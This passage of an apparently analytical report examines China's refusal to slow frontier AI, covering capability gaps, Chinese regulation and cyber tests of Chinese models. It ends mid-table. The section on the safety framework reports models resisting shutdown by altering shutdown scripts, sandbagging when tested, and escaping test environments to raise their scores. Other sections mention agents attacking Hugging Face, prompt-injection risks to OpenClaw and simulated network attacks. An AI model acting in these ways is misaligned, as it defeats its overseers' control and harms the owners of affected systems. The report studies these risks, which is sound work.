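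All the recent estimates put Chinese models behind American ones, but they measure different things. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that the best Chinese models score as well on dozens of tests as the best American models did six and a half months earlier. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates models by their public release and finds an average gap of about seven months. ChinaTalk's analyst thinks using release dates understates the American lead by about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

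Amodei himself gave a looser figure in his November essay, writing that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead (reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

Others compare scores directly. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 39 points, or 2.7%, in March. Euronews also says the gap was more than 1,300 points in May 2023, which looks like a mistake, because if 39 points are 2.7%, the top score is only about 1,450. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, which calculated that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June, down from 9% in May.

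| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, in Euronews | March 2026 | Scores of each country's best model | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | June 2026 | Performance of Chinese and American models | 6% |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3–6 months |
| Epoch, in Tom's Hardware | Autumn 2026 | Zhipu's open-weight GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |
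| Epoch, in ChinaTalk | Autumn 2026 | Release dates of models with similar ability, on average | About 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Late 2026 | When American models first matched today's Chinese scores | 6.5 months |
| Amodei, in Freedom Bunker | 30 November 2026 | His own judgement | Rarely more than 6–12 months |

The percentage gap and the gap in months are compatible, because half a year of progress may add only a few points on a test where all the strongest models score about the same. On a harder set of tests, the Artificial Analysis index, Tom's Hardware found the best American model at 65 and the best Chinese one at 47, a shortfall of about 28%. June's 6% came from a different index, so the two figures do not show that the gap more than quadrupled. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to widen to as much as nine months because of the new curbs on chip rental and distillation.

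China's position may also be weaker than a seven-month gap suggests. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. That advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the institute thinks Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the American advantage at only about seven times, perhaps because it compares whole countries rather than leading companies.

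A mutual slowdown could therefore keep China in second place for longer. If both countries halved their rate of progress, the difference in ability between their models would stay the same, but China would need about fourteen months to make the progress it now makes in seven. Chan says Chinese companies want to move faster instead, to narrow the gap.

However, a country that expects to fall further behind might welcome a limit on the leader. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports that in January senior figures at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu said China had only a slim chance of catching up, and blamed the chip controls. If they are right, China would lose little from a freeze, which would stop American companies from using their extra chips to pull away. An analyst told Semafor that the executives may have been lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's chips,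 so they may have exaggerated. But the argument for a freeze still holds for anyone who expects recursive self-improvement to favour the side with the most computing power.

People also use China's position in the AI race too freely to explain its refusal. Euronews argued in July that a country that has almost caught up doesn't typically agree to slow down. Others say a country that is behind won't agree either. If both are true, the size of the gap explains very little, and China would presumably also refuse if it were ahead, as the Trump administration has. The explanation is most useful when it leads to a prediction that could prove wrong, such as that Beijing would become more interested in mutual limits once its models were level with American ones.

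This explanation predicts that evidence of danger in a Chinese model would not be enough to make Beijing slow down. Beijing might forbid the model's release and still train the next one, because stopping alone would put China at the same disadvantage as before. To slow down, it would want something in return, such as access to chips or American limits stricter than its own. The evidence could even make restraint less attractive. If testers found that a Chinese model could carry out cyberattacks as well as the best American ones, the finding would reveal a danger, but some officials would also take it as proof that China was catching up.

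### How far off the danger looks

Chan offers a different reason. The leading American companies think that recursive self-improvement may soon reach a takeoff, the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to control. Chinese companies are also working on self-improvement, he writes, but they have less computing power, are progressing more slowly, and believe the technology is a long way from takeoff. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, and for now they worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that say the wrong things about Taiwan, and social unrest.

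Other sources partly support this. In The Star's *Why US should adopt ‘Chinese approach’ in AI* (2025), an expert defended the Chinese picture of AI progress and said there had historically been "no giant-step function". The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes members of China's policy elite warning that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are overhyped. According to the Freedom Frequency, some Chinese researchers think combining AI with robots is the better route to general intelligence. Someone who believes that would be less afraid of a model that improves itself inside a data centre, because robots take time to build.

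Chan, though, is describing Chinese companies' beliefs as an outsider. Zhipu's plan for a self-training model and the Tencent scientist's casual remark about self-improvement suggest that neither company fears it or considers it remote.

### The Hong Kong forum of 2 December

Three senior Chinese advisers discussed AI self-improvement at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong on 2 December, two days after Amodei and Altman published their latest essays. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology held the forum with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore. The advisers' remarks became known abroad largely through one South China Morning Post article, which other outlets retold. Xinhua's report quotes university leaders and Hong Kong's justice secretary but not the advisers, and it does not mention the dispute over slowing down.

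Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Development is paramount." According to Faisal, he did not want restrictions that hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another". But he made an exception for systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

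Read literally, this exception could cover almost every frontier model, because developers routinely find abilities they did not design for. Gao presumably meant something narrower, such as a system that escapes its operators' control. Even under that reading, a model that builds its own successor without people would be an obvious candidate for restriction, and Amodei's proposed speed limit is aimed at the same kind of system. The two men disagree about AI progress in general but may be fairly close on the most dangerous part of it.

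Gong Ke heads a Chinese institute that studies AI development strategy. He wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace of AI, rather than powerful figures with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting. The comparison supports more restraint than he may have intended. Aviation authorities do not let a new type of airliner carry passengers until they certify it, and they can ground a whole fleet after a crash. A regulator with the same powers over AI models could stop a release, though not necessarily the training that preceded it.

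Xue Lan, who moderated the discussion and leads Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, was more cautious. He warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it. That is a serious problem for Gao's exception, because a rule that covers only systems that will rewrite their goals may take effect too late if nobody can identify those systems beforehand. A regulator who accepted Xue's point would have to restrict some models before anyone had proved them dangerous.

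Xue also said that recursive self-improvement has already begun in the industry, according to *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, on the Turkish site DonanımHaber. The panel reportedly agreed that the industry is already dealing with it. So these advisers accepted much of Amodei's assessment but still rejected his call to slow AI development. They are only three people, and none makes policy, but their remarks count against the idea that China refuses because its experts think the danger is distant.

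### What other scientists and the public think

Some Chinese scientists have gone much further. In 2023, several mainland and Hong Kong experts backed an open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. Others in the field criticised the letter for spreading fear. That May, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, signed a Center for AI Safety statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

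*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects further examples. Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term. Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, warned that once large models are intelligent enough, "they will deceive people". MIRI wants an international halt to superintelligence development, and chose these examples because they are promising. They show that respected Chinese scientists can express such fears in public, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

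The best-known figure on public opinion comes from a Stanford report, cited by The Freedom Frequency, in which 84% of Chinese people are optimistic about AI, more than twice the American share. The Freedom Frequency doesn't give the wording of the question or the size of the sample. The figure suggests that Chinese leaders face less public pressure to slow down than American ones, but it doesn't show whether people fear losing control of AI, since they can fear that and still expect AI to improve their lives.

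If Beijing's main reason for refusing were a belief that the danger is distant, evidence from Chinese models should have a direct effect. Beijing would not need an American concession first, because it would be acting to protect itself. But the evidence would have to contradict that belief. A test showing that a model could help someone make a bioweapon would reveal a serious danger but provide no evidence about takeoff. A Chinese model that had resisted correction, or had improved its successor without its developers' help, would contradict the belief much more directly.

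### Growth at home and users abroad

China's economic plans give its leaders another reason to refuse. The current Five-Year Plan makes AI adoption one of the main development strategies, and local governments attract AI companies with funding and cheaper rent, according to the News International. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes the government's AI Plus programme, which is meant to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research and public services. Leaders who expect AI to raise productivity in all these fields will be reluctant to call it a threat.

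Open-weight models also serve China's foreign policy. Schaefer says that roughly 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face (those adapted from an existing model) are now built on Chinese base models. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), published in the Global Times, presents the open release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as part of what China offers the world. Xi also promoted open source and AI as a public good at the Shanghai conference in July, where 29 countries became founding signatories of the Chinese-led AI cooperation organisation, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

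China is in second place, and the expert in the Star describes giving models away as the usual choice of a follower that wants more users. It brings in little money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, 80,000 Hours estimates. But giving models away gains China influence, because developers abroad who build on Chinese models have a reason to keep using them.

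But neither aim requires China to build more dangerous models as fast as possible. Factories can use existing AI, which would remain available if development slowed. If China cares mainly about putting AI to use, it should lose less from a slowdown at the frontier than the United States would, because American companies depend more on having the best model. The argument is weaker for influence abroad, because foreign developers may switch to whoever offers the strongest free model. But even then, China mainly has to stay ahead of other open-weight models.

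Beijing is also willing to restrain AI when it sees an economic reason. The Jamestown Foundation reports that officials have warned against "disorderly competition and blind expansion" in connection with AI Plus, and that the People's Daily has urged regions not to copy one another. These warnings concern wasteful investment, not catastrophic risk, but they show that a government can put development first without wanting every AI project to go ahead.

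If growth and influence are the main motives, Beijing should respond to a dangerous Chinese model with the narrowest limit that would work. It might stop the developer from publishing the model's parameters, block certain users or ban particular uses, and leave the rest of the industry alone. It would consider a general slowdown only if those measures failed. Gao's exception fits this prediction well.

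Beijing would probably end open release before changing anything else. Schaefer thinks only a major security incident could change its approach to open-weight models, and she expects it to restrict their release and not share what happened. The Asia Society cites reports that Beijing was already considering export restrictions on advanced domestic models, although the heads of Chinese laboratories said they had felt no government pressure to close their models. Such restrictions might not be about safety, since a government might also want to keep valuable technology from its rivals.

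### Which explanations fit best

Beijing's refusal is now harder to explain by a belief that the danger is distant. Between June and December, the premier, Xi, the Party's theory journal and the advisers in Hong Kong all discussed losing control of AI or self-improving AI. China also published a third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers recursive self-improvement. Yet Beijing's attitude to slowing down did not visibly change. If doubt about the danger had been the main obstacle, growing concern should have produced at least some interest in slowing down. But leaders can mention a danger in a speech while privately thinking it is decades away, so the explanation may still hold for some of them.

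Chinese commentators cite distrust more openly than any other reason, though it may not be the most important. Governments like reasons that blame the other side. But Anthropic's own publications give unusually good support for this one, and it explains why Beijing can share some of Amodei's fears and still reject his plan. No Chinese official has said that the country refuses because it is behind, which would be awkward to admit. That explanation has to be inferred from Chinese companies' efforts to catch up.

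Distrust and China's trailing position together probably best explain its refusal to coordinate. They are hard to separate because the export controls contribute to both, by making Beijing suspicious and keeping it behind. If Washington lifted the controls and Beijing became more willing to talk, nobody could be sure whether the cause was less distrust or a stronger position. The chip shortage also contributes to the belief that takeoff is distant, if Chan is right about where that belief comes from. Growth and influence explain less about the refusal, since pacing would leave most uses of AI unaffected, but more about the kind of domestic rules Beijing would prefer.

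Two developments would help show whether Beijing refuses out of distrust or because it is behind. If it became interested in mutual limits after Chinese models caught up, it had probably been refusing because it was behind. If the United Nations proposed the same limits as Amodei, but without export controls, and Beijing accepted them while still behind, distrust had probably been the obstacle. The second would be easier to try, because Xi has already urged the United Nations to take a leading role in regulating AI.

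## How China restricts AI at home

Chinese regulators already decide which AI services the public may use. Their rules are better evidence of what worries them than their speeches, because Chinese companies must spend time and money complying with the rules. Most of the binding rules deal with what AI tells people and how people use it. Catastrophic risk appears mainly in guidance. In 2026, however, the government began to act on one part of that risk, the behaviour of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves.

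### How a chatbot gets permission

Chan writes that most new public-facing models must be registered with the government and pass a battery of tests before release. The requirement comes from interim measures on generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies issued in July 2023. It applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any chatbot open to the public.

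The company first tests its own model. A 2024 standard from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, requires the company to check samples of its training data for illegal content and write at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the answers in a random sample must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. Another 500 questions test whether the model answers when it should, so a chatbot that refuses everything would fail.

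The company then sends its results, its keyword blocklist and other documents to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which runs its own tests on the model. If the office is satisfied, it forwards the application to the national administration for the final decision. Companies that build a product on somebody else's approved model follow a simpler procedure.

The standard lists 31 harms in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state or split the country. The other four are discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine where mistakes are dangerous. The standard also advises companies to watch for AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps make biological or chemical weapons, but these dangers are not among the 31 and have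 no pass mark. A tester might flag a weapons recipe as terrorism, but a model could pass without anyone measuring how much it would help a competent terrorist.

Still, the procedure gives regulators power over when a product comes out. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story, reports that in 2023 Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the Cyberspace Administration finished its rules. Several major products came out after the rules took effect that August. Beijing held products back even though China was behind the United States then too. But the companies could keep training models while they waited.

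Regulators have since added rules for specific problems. In 2025, China became the first country to require labels on AI-generated content, according to Mint's *China’s OpenClaw Frenzy Tests Xi’s Approach to Regulate AI*. The Chinese industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026) reported that interim measures on humanlike AI services took effect in mid-July 2026. Chan links such rules to official worries about psychological dependence and children's safety.

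### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most detailed official treatment of catastrophic risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 writes under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. TC260 released the first version in September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 (Lin, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, 2025), and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

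A memo by MIRI quotes version 3.0, but MIRI probably added the quotation when it updated the memo on 13 October, after the framework had come out. The memo's July edition does not contain the quotation, so the April 2026 date in its web address does not seem to contradict the last of these dates.

Version 3.0 appeared on the day Guo Jiakun complained of fear-mongering. The next day, he cited Version 3.0 as evidence of China's safeguards and said countries should act promptly to prevent AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

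TC260 has written about loss of control since version 1.0, when, according to CNA, it considered it possible that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0 added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. TC260 proposed that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers should install circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Circuit breakers are a reasonable precaution, but they would be of little use if a system had learned to disable them.

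TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown scripts. According to these reports, other models deliberately did worse when they detected that they were being tested, and some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no model or company, but the break-ins closely resemble the attack on Hugging Face. It also writes that AI already shows a tendency towards recursive self-improvement, and that whether AI development will exceed human control "demands attention and vigilance" (English text as quoted by MIRI).

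In version 2.0, TC260 already warned that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of their training data. Version 3.0 describes how an attacker could launch a complex cyberattack with instructions in ordinary language, and how an AI agent might start an attack on its own while pursuing a legitimate task.

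TC260 also worries about open-weight models. In version 2.0, it said they would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". It proposed more assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. In version 3.0, TC260 said that users may remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. This is a problem for Beijing because the open models Xi offers to developing countries have the same weakness.

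The most visible change from version 2.0 is the attention to agents and robots, which TC260 now treats as separate categories of risk. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng says that what agents do online now has effects in the physical world. A new appendix would give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, and would require human approval for high-risk operations, according to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...* (2026), a commentary on the Korean news site OhmyNews. The commentary compares this to managing staff, from hiring to the return of credentials when they leave.

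OhmyNews also reports that version 3.0 has five risk levels. TC260 grades risk by where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. This makes sense for products, but it may underrate a very capable unreleased model, which would score low on the first two factors.

The framework also uses "safety" much more broadly than Amodei does. TC260 counts threats to ideology as safety risks, along with countries using export controls to cut off the supply of chips, though it doesn't name the United States. If an American negotiator proposed talks on AI safety risks, China might therefore include export controls among them. TC260 also calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same sentence that promises to study shared norms for catastrophic risk.

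None of this is binding law. In an interview in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen compares the framework to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. A Chinese company that ignored the framework would therefore be taking a risk, even though none of its articles carries a penalty.

Some of its recommendations have also become rules. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework, and the standards on labelling AI content later came into force. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. That is plausible for labels, which cost little to apply and which the Party wants anyway, but a standard that kept a leading Chinese model off the market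 would be much harder to agree on.

### The missing AI law

China had no general AI law as of reporting from March 2026. The State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it from the 2025 plan. According to Mint, which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, the government has avoided a sweeping law like the European Union's and has dealt with specific problems through separate measures since 2022. Sheehan told Bloomberg that AI moves so fast that a regulation may be out of date almost as soon as it is written.

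Separate measures are quicker to write and change than a general law, but the ministries that issue them can impose only warnings and modest fines on their own authority. For heavier penalties, they depend on laws that China's legislature has already passed, such as those on cybersecurity and data. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, effective from January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but sets no test that a model must pass. A general law could give a regulator clear authority over training. If the draft law returned to the legislative plan with that power in it, that would be much stronger evidence of a policy change than another edition of the framework.

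### OpenClaw and the speed of regulators

OpenClaw, an agent developed by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, appeared in November 2025. It can sort a user's email, book restaurants and check in for flights. By March 2026 it was so popular in China that hundreds of people queued outside a shop in Shenzhen for help installing it, and Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese companies had launched their own versions of it or compatible tools.

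The evidence against OpenClaw was modest. The tool needs broad access to private data, can communicate with the outside world, and reads material that strangers may have written, so a hostile message could trick it into giving away files. One user reported that it had sent hundreds of unwanted messages. Officials acted on this evidence within weeks of the tool becoming popular, before any disaster had occurred.

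Government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office computers, according to The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*. Some had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. Some employees also could not use it on personal phones connected to the company's network, and one source said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. The article relies on anonymous sources who had seen or heard of the notices, and ministries asked for comment did not immediately respond.

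The Straits Times reports that some notices about OpenClaw only required prior approval, although the Tom's Hardware headline *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* suggests a general ban.

Other bodies acted in public. Through its vulnerability database, the industry ministry told users to install only the latest official version, give it as few permissions as possible and keep its logs switched on. The central bank called for caution with AI in finance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, announced that trials of standards for trustworthy agents would start in late March. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium said that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technology extraordinarily quickly, but that people were adopting agents even faster.

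Meanwhile, local governments in cities such as Wuxi and Hefei were offering companies money to build on OpenClaw. A district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000). The central government wanted to keep the tool away from state secrets and bank records, but does not seem to have minded its spread elsewhere.

In May the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a more general policy on agents, which lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. CNA reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final decision. In June, China's computer emergency response centre warned about malicious "skills", add-ons for agents that can expose sensitive data or trick users into running software that mines cryptocurrency (Chang, 2026, *China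 sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails*). The government has since begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the world's first.

OpenClaw was probably not the only cause. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, in April, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. But the sequence shows that Chinese regulators can go from an early warning to a national policy in about two months. It is less useful for predicting how they would handle a dangerous Chinese model, because OpenClaw was foreign and mainly threatened data. Officials could also restrict it in sensitive offices with little harm to the AI industry and without making any Chinese laboratory stop development.

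### The safety association

In February 2025, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside an AI summit in Paris. They present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Its more modest Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and puts development before safety.

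The association is more accurately called a network. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University. Members include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist; and Xue Lan, who moderated the Hong Kong discussion in December. MIRI also lists Zeng Yi. Xue advises the State Council, which gives the association a route to policymakers.

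When Singer and colleagues studied it in June 2025, it had no power to regulate Chinese developers and, unlike the British and American institutes, did not test frontier models itself. It mainly represented China in discussions abroad, and it also advised the government. The government seems to support it, though their exact relationship is unclear. Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing backed it mostly to get a place in international discussions.

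Some of the association's members test models, including for whether they would help people make dangerous chemicals. Although the quality of this work is sometimes unclear, it means that Chinese institutions close to the government could find evidence of catastrophic risk in Chinese models. The association gives them no authority to act on that evidence.

At an association meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, CAICT and other members released safety commitments for Chinese companies. The commitments add frontier risks and international cooperation to an industry pledge from December 2024, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (*《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, 2025). CAICT planned to work with the signatories on disclosure and testing. The commitments are voluntary, and their value depends on whether CAICT publishes results that embarrass a signatory.

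### Are these promising signals?

MIRI thinks statements by Chinese officials and scientists show a desire to coordinate on AI. Most items in its memo are speeches or declarations. The passage from version 3.0 is better evidence than most of them because it comes from the body that writes China's technical standards.

TC260 also seems to be acting on instructions from China's top leadership. When Xi called in July for AI to stay under human control, he listed laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response as the means. Two months later, TC260 listed the same measures in the same order in version 3.0. The people who write the tests have therefore picked up Xi's wording, although slogans can spread this way without changing anything.

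MIRI's memo omits the less encouraging parts of the framework, such as the priority for innovation and the complaint about export controls. Sheehan and Singer are more cautious. They think the control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules and probably will continue to. Chan largely agrees. The standards chatbots must meet support this view, since companies have to prove that their models handle politics correctly but not that the models can't help a bioterrorist.

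I think this objection is right about the current rules but overstates the importance of the motive. A Party that wants to control what people read has at least as much reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. Under the censorship system, regulators already question models before release and block those that fail, so adding a test for help with bioweapons would mean revising a standard rather than creating a new agency. They would need better tests than they have, because Sheehan and Singer find that China's evaluation of frontier risks lags behind America's.

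The agent policy is also a partial exception to the objection. It deals with systems that act outside their operators' control, which is close to one of Amodei's concerns, and the planned standard would make some of it mandatory. But none of this shows that China wants to coordinate with Washington. Sheehan and Singer think version 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese officials and companies and lays no groundwork for a specific international agreement. MIRI's evidence is therefore more promising for tighter rules within China than for the international halt MIRI wants.

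### Could any rule stop a training run?

No published Chinese rule limits the capability of the models a company may train. Among the rules on chatbots, the 2023 measures come closest to such a limit by requiring lawful training data, but they exempt companies and institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. Even for a public chatbot, the government's tests come after the expensive part of training is over.

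| Measure | Status | Main concern | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research ethics review (2023) | Binding | Ethical risks of research | Before and during a project |
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | Political content, discrimination, people's rights | Mainly before public release |
| Labelling rules (2025) | Binding | AI content that people mistake for real | When content appears |
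| Agent policy (May 2026) | Government policy | Improper behaviour by agents, data security | While companies build and run agents |
| Humanlike AI measures (July 2026) | Binding | Dependence on chatbots, children's safety | While a service operates |
| Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | Nearly all AI risks, including loss of control | From research to use |
| Agent safety standard | In drafting | Agent safety | Once the government adopts it |

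China's research ethics rules have little to do with frontier AI, but they are the rules that could most plausibly stop a training run. Trial measures issued in 2023 by the science ministry and other bodies require institutions doing ethically sensitive research, including on AI, to have it reviewed by an ethics committee. The committee can reject a project, or suspend or end one it has already approved. In principle, it could stop the training of a model that showed signs of escaping control. But the committee usually belongs to the institution doing the research, and the measures set no capability threshold at which it must act. No committee is publicly known to have stopped a frontier model.

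The government could also stop a company without using any of these rules. A call from a senior official would probably be enough, and the Party's campaign against Alibaba and other internet companies showed that it is willing to act against its most successful firms. But an official would have to know about the training run and understand why it was dangerous, and no rule requires developers to report their training runs or the dangers. This gap matters most for recursive self-improvement, because a company can spend months using a model to build its successor without offering the model to the public, and so without applying for registration.

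## What tests and incidents show about Chinese models

Chinese developers don't have to report dangers in their models, so outsiders learn about them mainly from voluntarily published tests and a few companies' admissions. Most of the tests measure hacking ability. The admissions are rarer but contain more information about loss of control.

### Four grades of evidence

A government that doesn't want to act can dismiss some kinds of evidence much more easily than others. The weakest of four grades of evidence is a benchmark score, which measures how well a model does on a fixed set of questions or tasks that need dangerous knowledge or skill. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 38.6% on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6%. These figures appear in *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全*, the Chinese journal Wenhua Zongheng's 2026 translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security,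 a Washington think tank. An official could answer that the knowledge is in textbooks, or that answering questions about viruses is very different from growing one.

Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. In an independent audit, Agarwal (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 both on Moonshot's own service, with step-by-step reasoning and the company's filter switched on, and on a copy hosted by another company, with neither. The results differed so much that he considers single scores too unstable for policy use.

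A controlled user study is stronger evidence. Researchers give some volunteers the model and others only ordinary internet search, then compare how far each group gets with a task that stands in for a dangerous one. If the group with the model does better, an official could object that the volunteers were few or unlike real terrorists, but would still have to explain the difference.

The next grade of evidence is dangerous behaviour that testers or developers observe, such as a model deceiving them or getting around its controls. This is easy to dismiss if the testers told the model to misbehave or put it in a contrived situation, but harder if it happened during ordinary work and the company has the logs. Even then, officials can call it an engineering fault that the company has since repaired.

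An incident that causes serious damage is the hardest evidence to dismiss because it has victims. But officials can still dispute the cause, especially after a cyberattack, when it may be unclear which model the attackers used and how much of the attack it carried out. A government may also find it easier to hide an incident within its borders than to hide a test result that anyone with the model can reproduce.

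### Hacking

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have published some of the most careful tests of Chinese models. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models on cyber tasks with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

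AISI's comparison covers only hacking. CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2 more broadly and found it similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is six months older. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is only four months older. A Chinese model can therefore be closer to the frontier in a dangerous skill than in overall ability.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights (the trained parameters). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relied partly on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The test measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never ran code of its own choosing on the target, which is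 the most serious outcome. The best American models, with their outer safeguards switched off for the test, did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

The institutes also tested models on a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The two most capable American models completed the attack six and seven times.

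UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack a small, poorly defended network by itself when told to and given initial access. However, the simulation had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. In Hong Kong, Shen (2026) reported the results as a sign that China is behind, in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. An official in Beijing could likewise cite them as proof that American models are more dangerous. The one attack Kimi K3 completed is more awkward for Beijing, because Moonshot was about to let anyone download the model.

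Zhipu's next model did much better. The company presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August and wrote in its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, that its cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Zhipu had kept the base model from GLM-5.2 and only trained it further. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI, the company had rewarded the model for finding security flaws but had not intended such a large improvement in exploiting them. This is a Chinese example of the problem Xue Lan raised in Hong Kong, that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross a limit.

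The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that GLM-5.3, from Zhipu (now Z.ai), scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was slower at turning them into attacks. In two hours, GLM-5.3 completed 105 of these attack tasks and Mythos 5 completed 181. These are Zhipu's own results, and nobody had independently checked them at the time.

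In October, Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The ExploitBench scores rose quickly from one Chinese release to the next:

| Model | Released | ExploitBench score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
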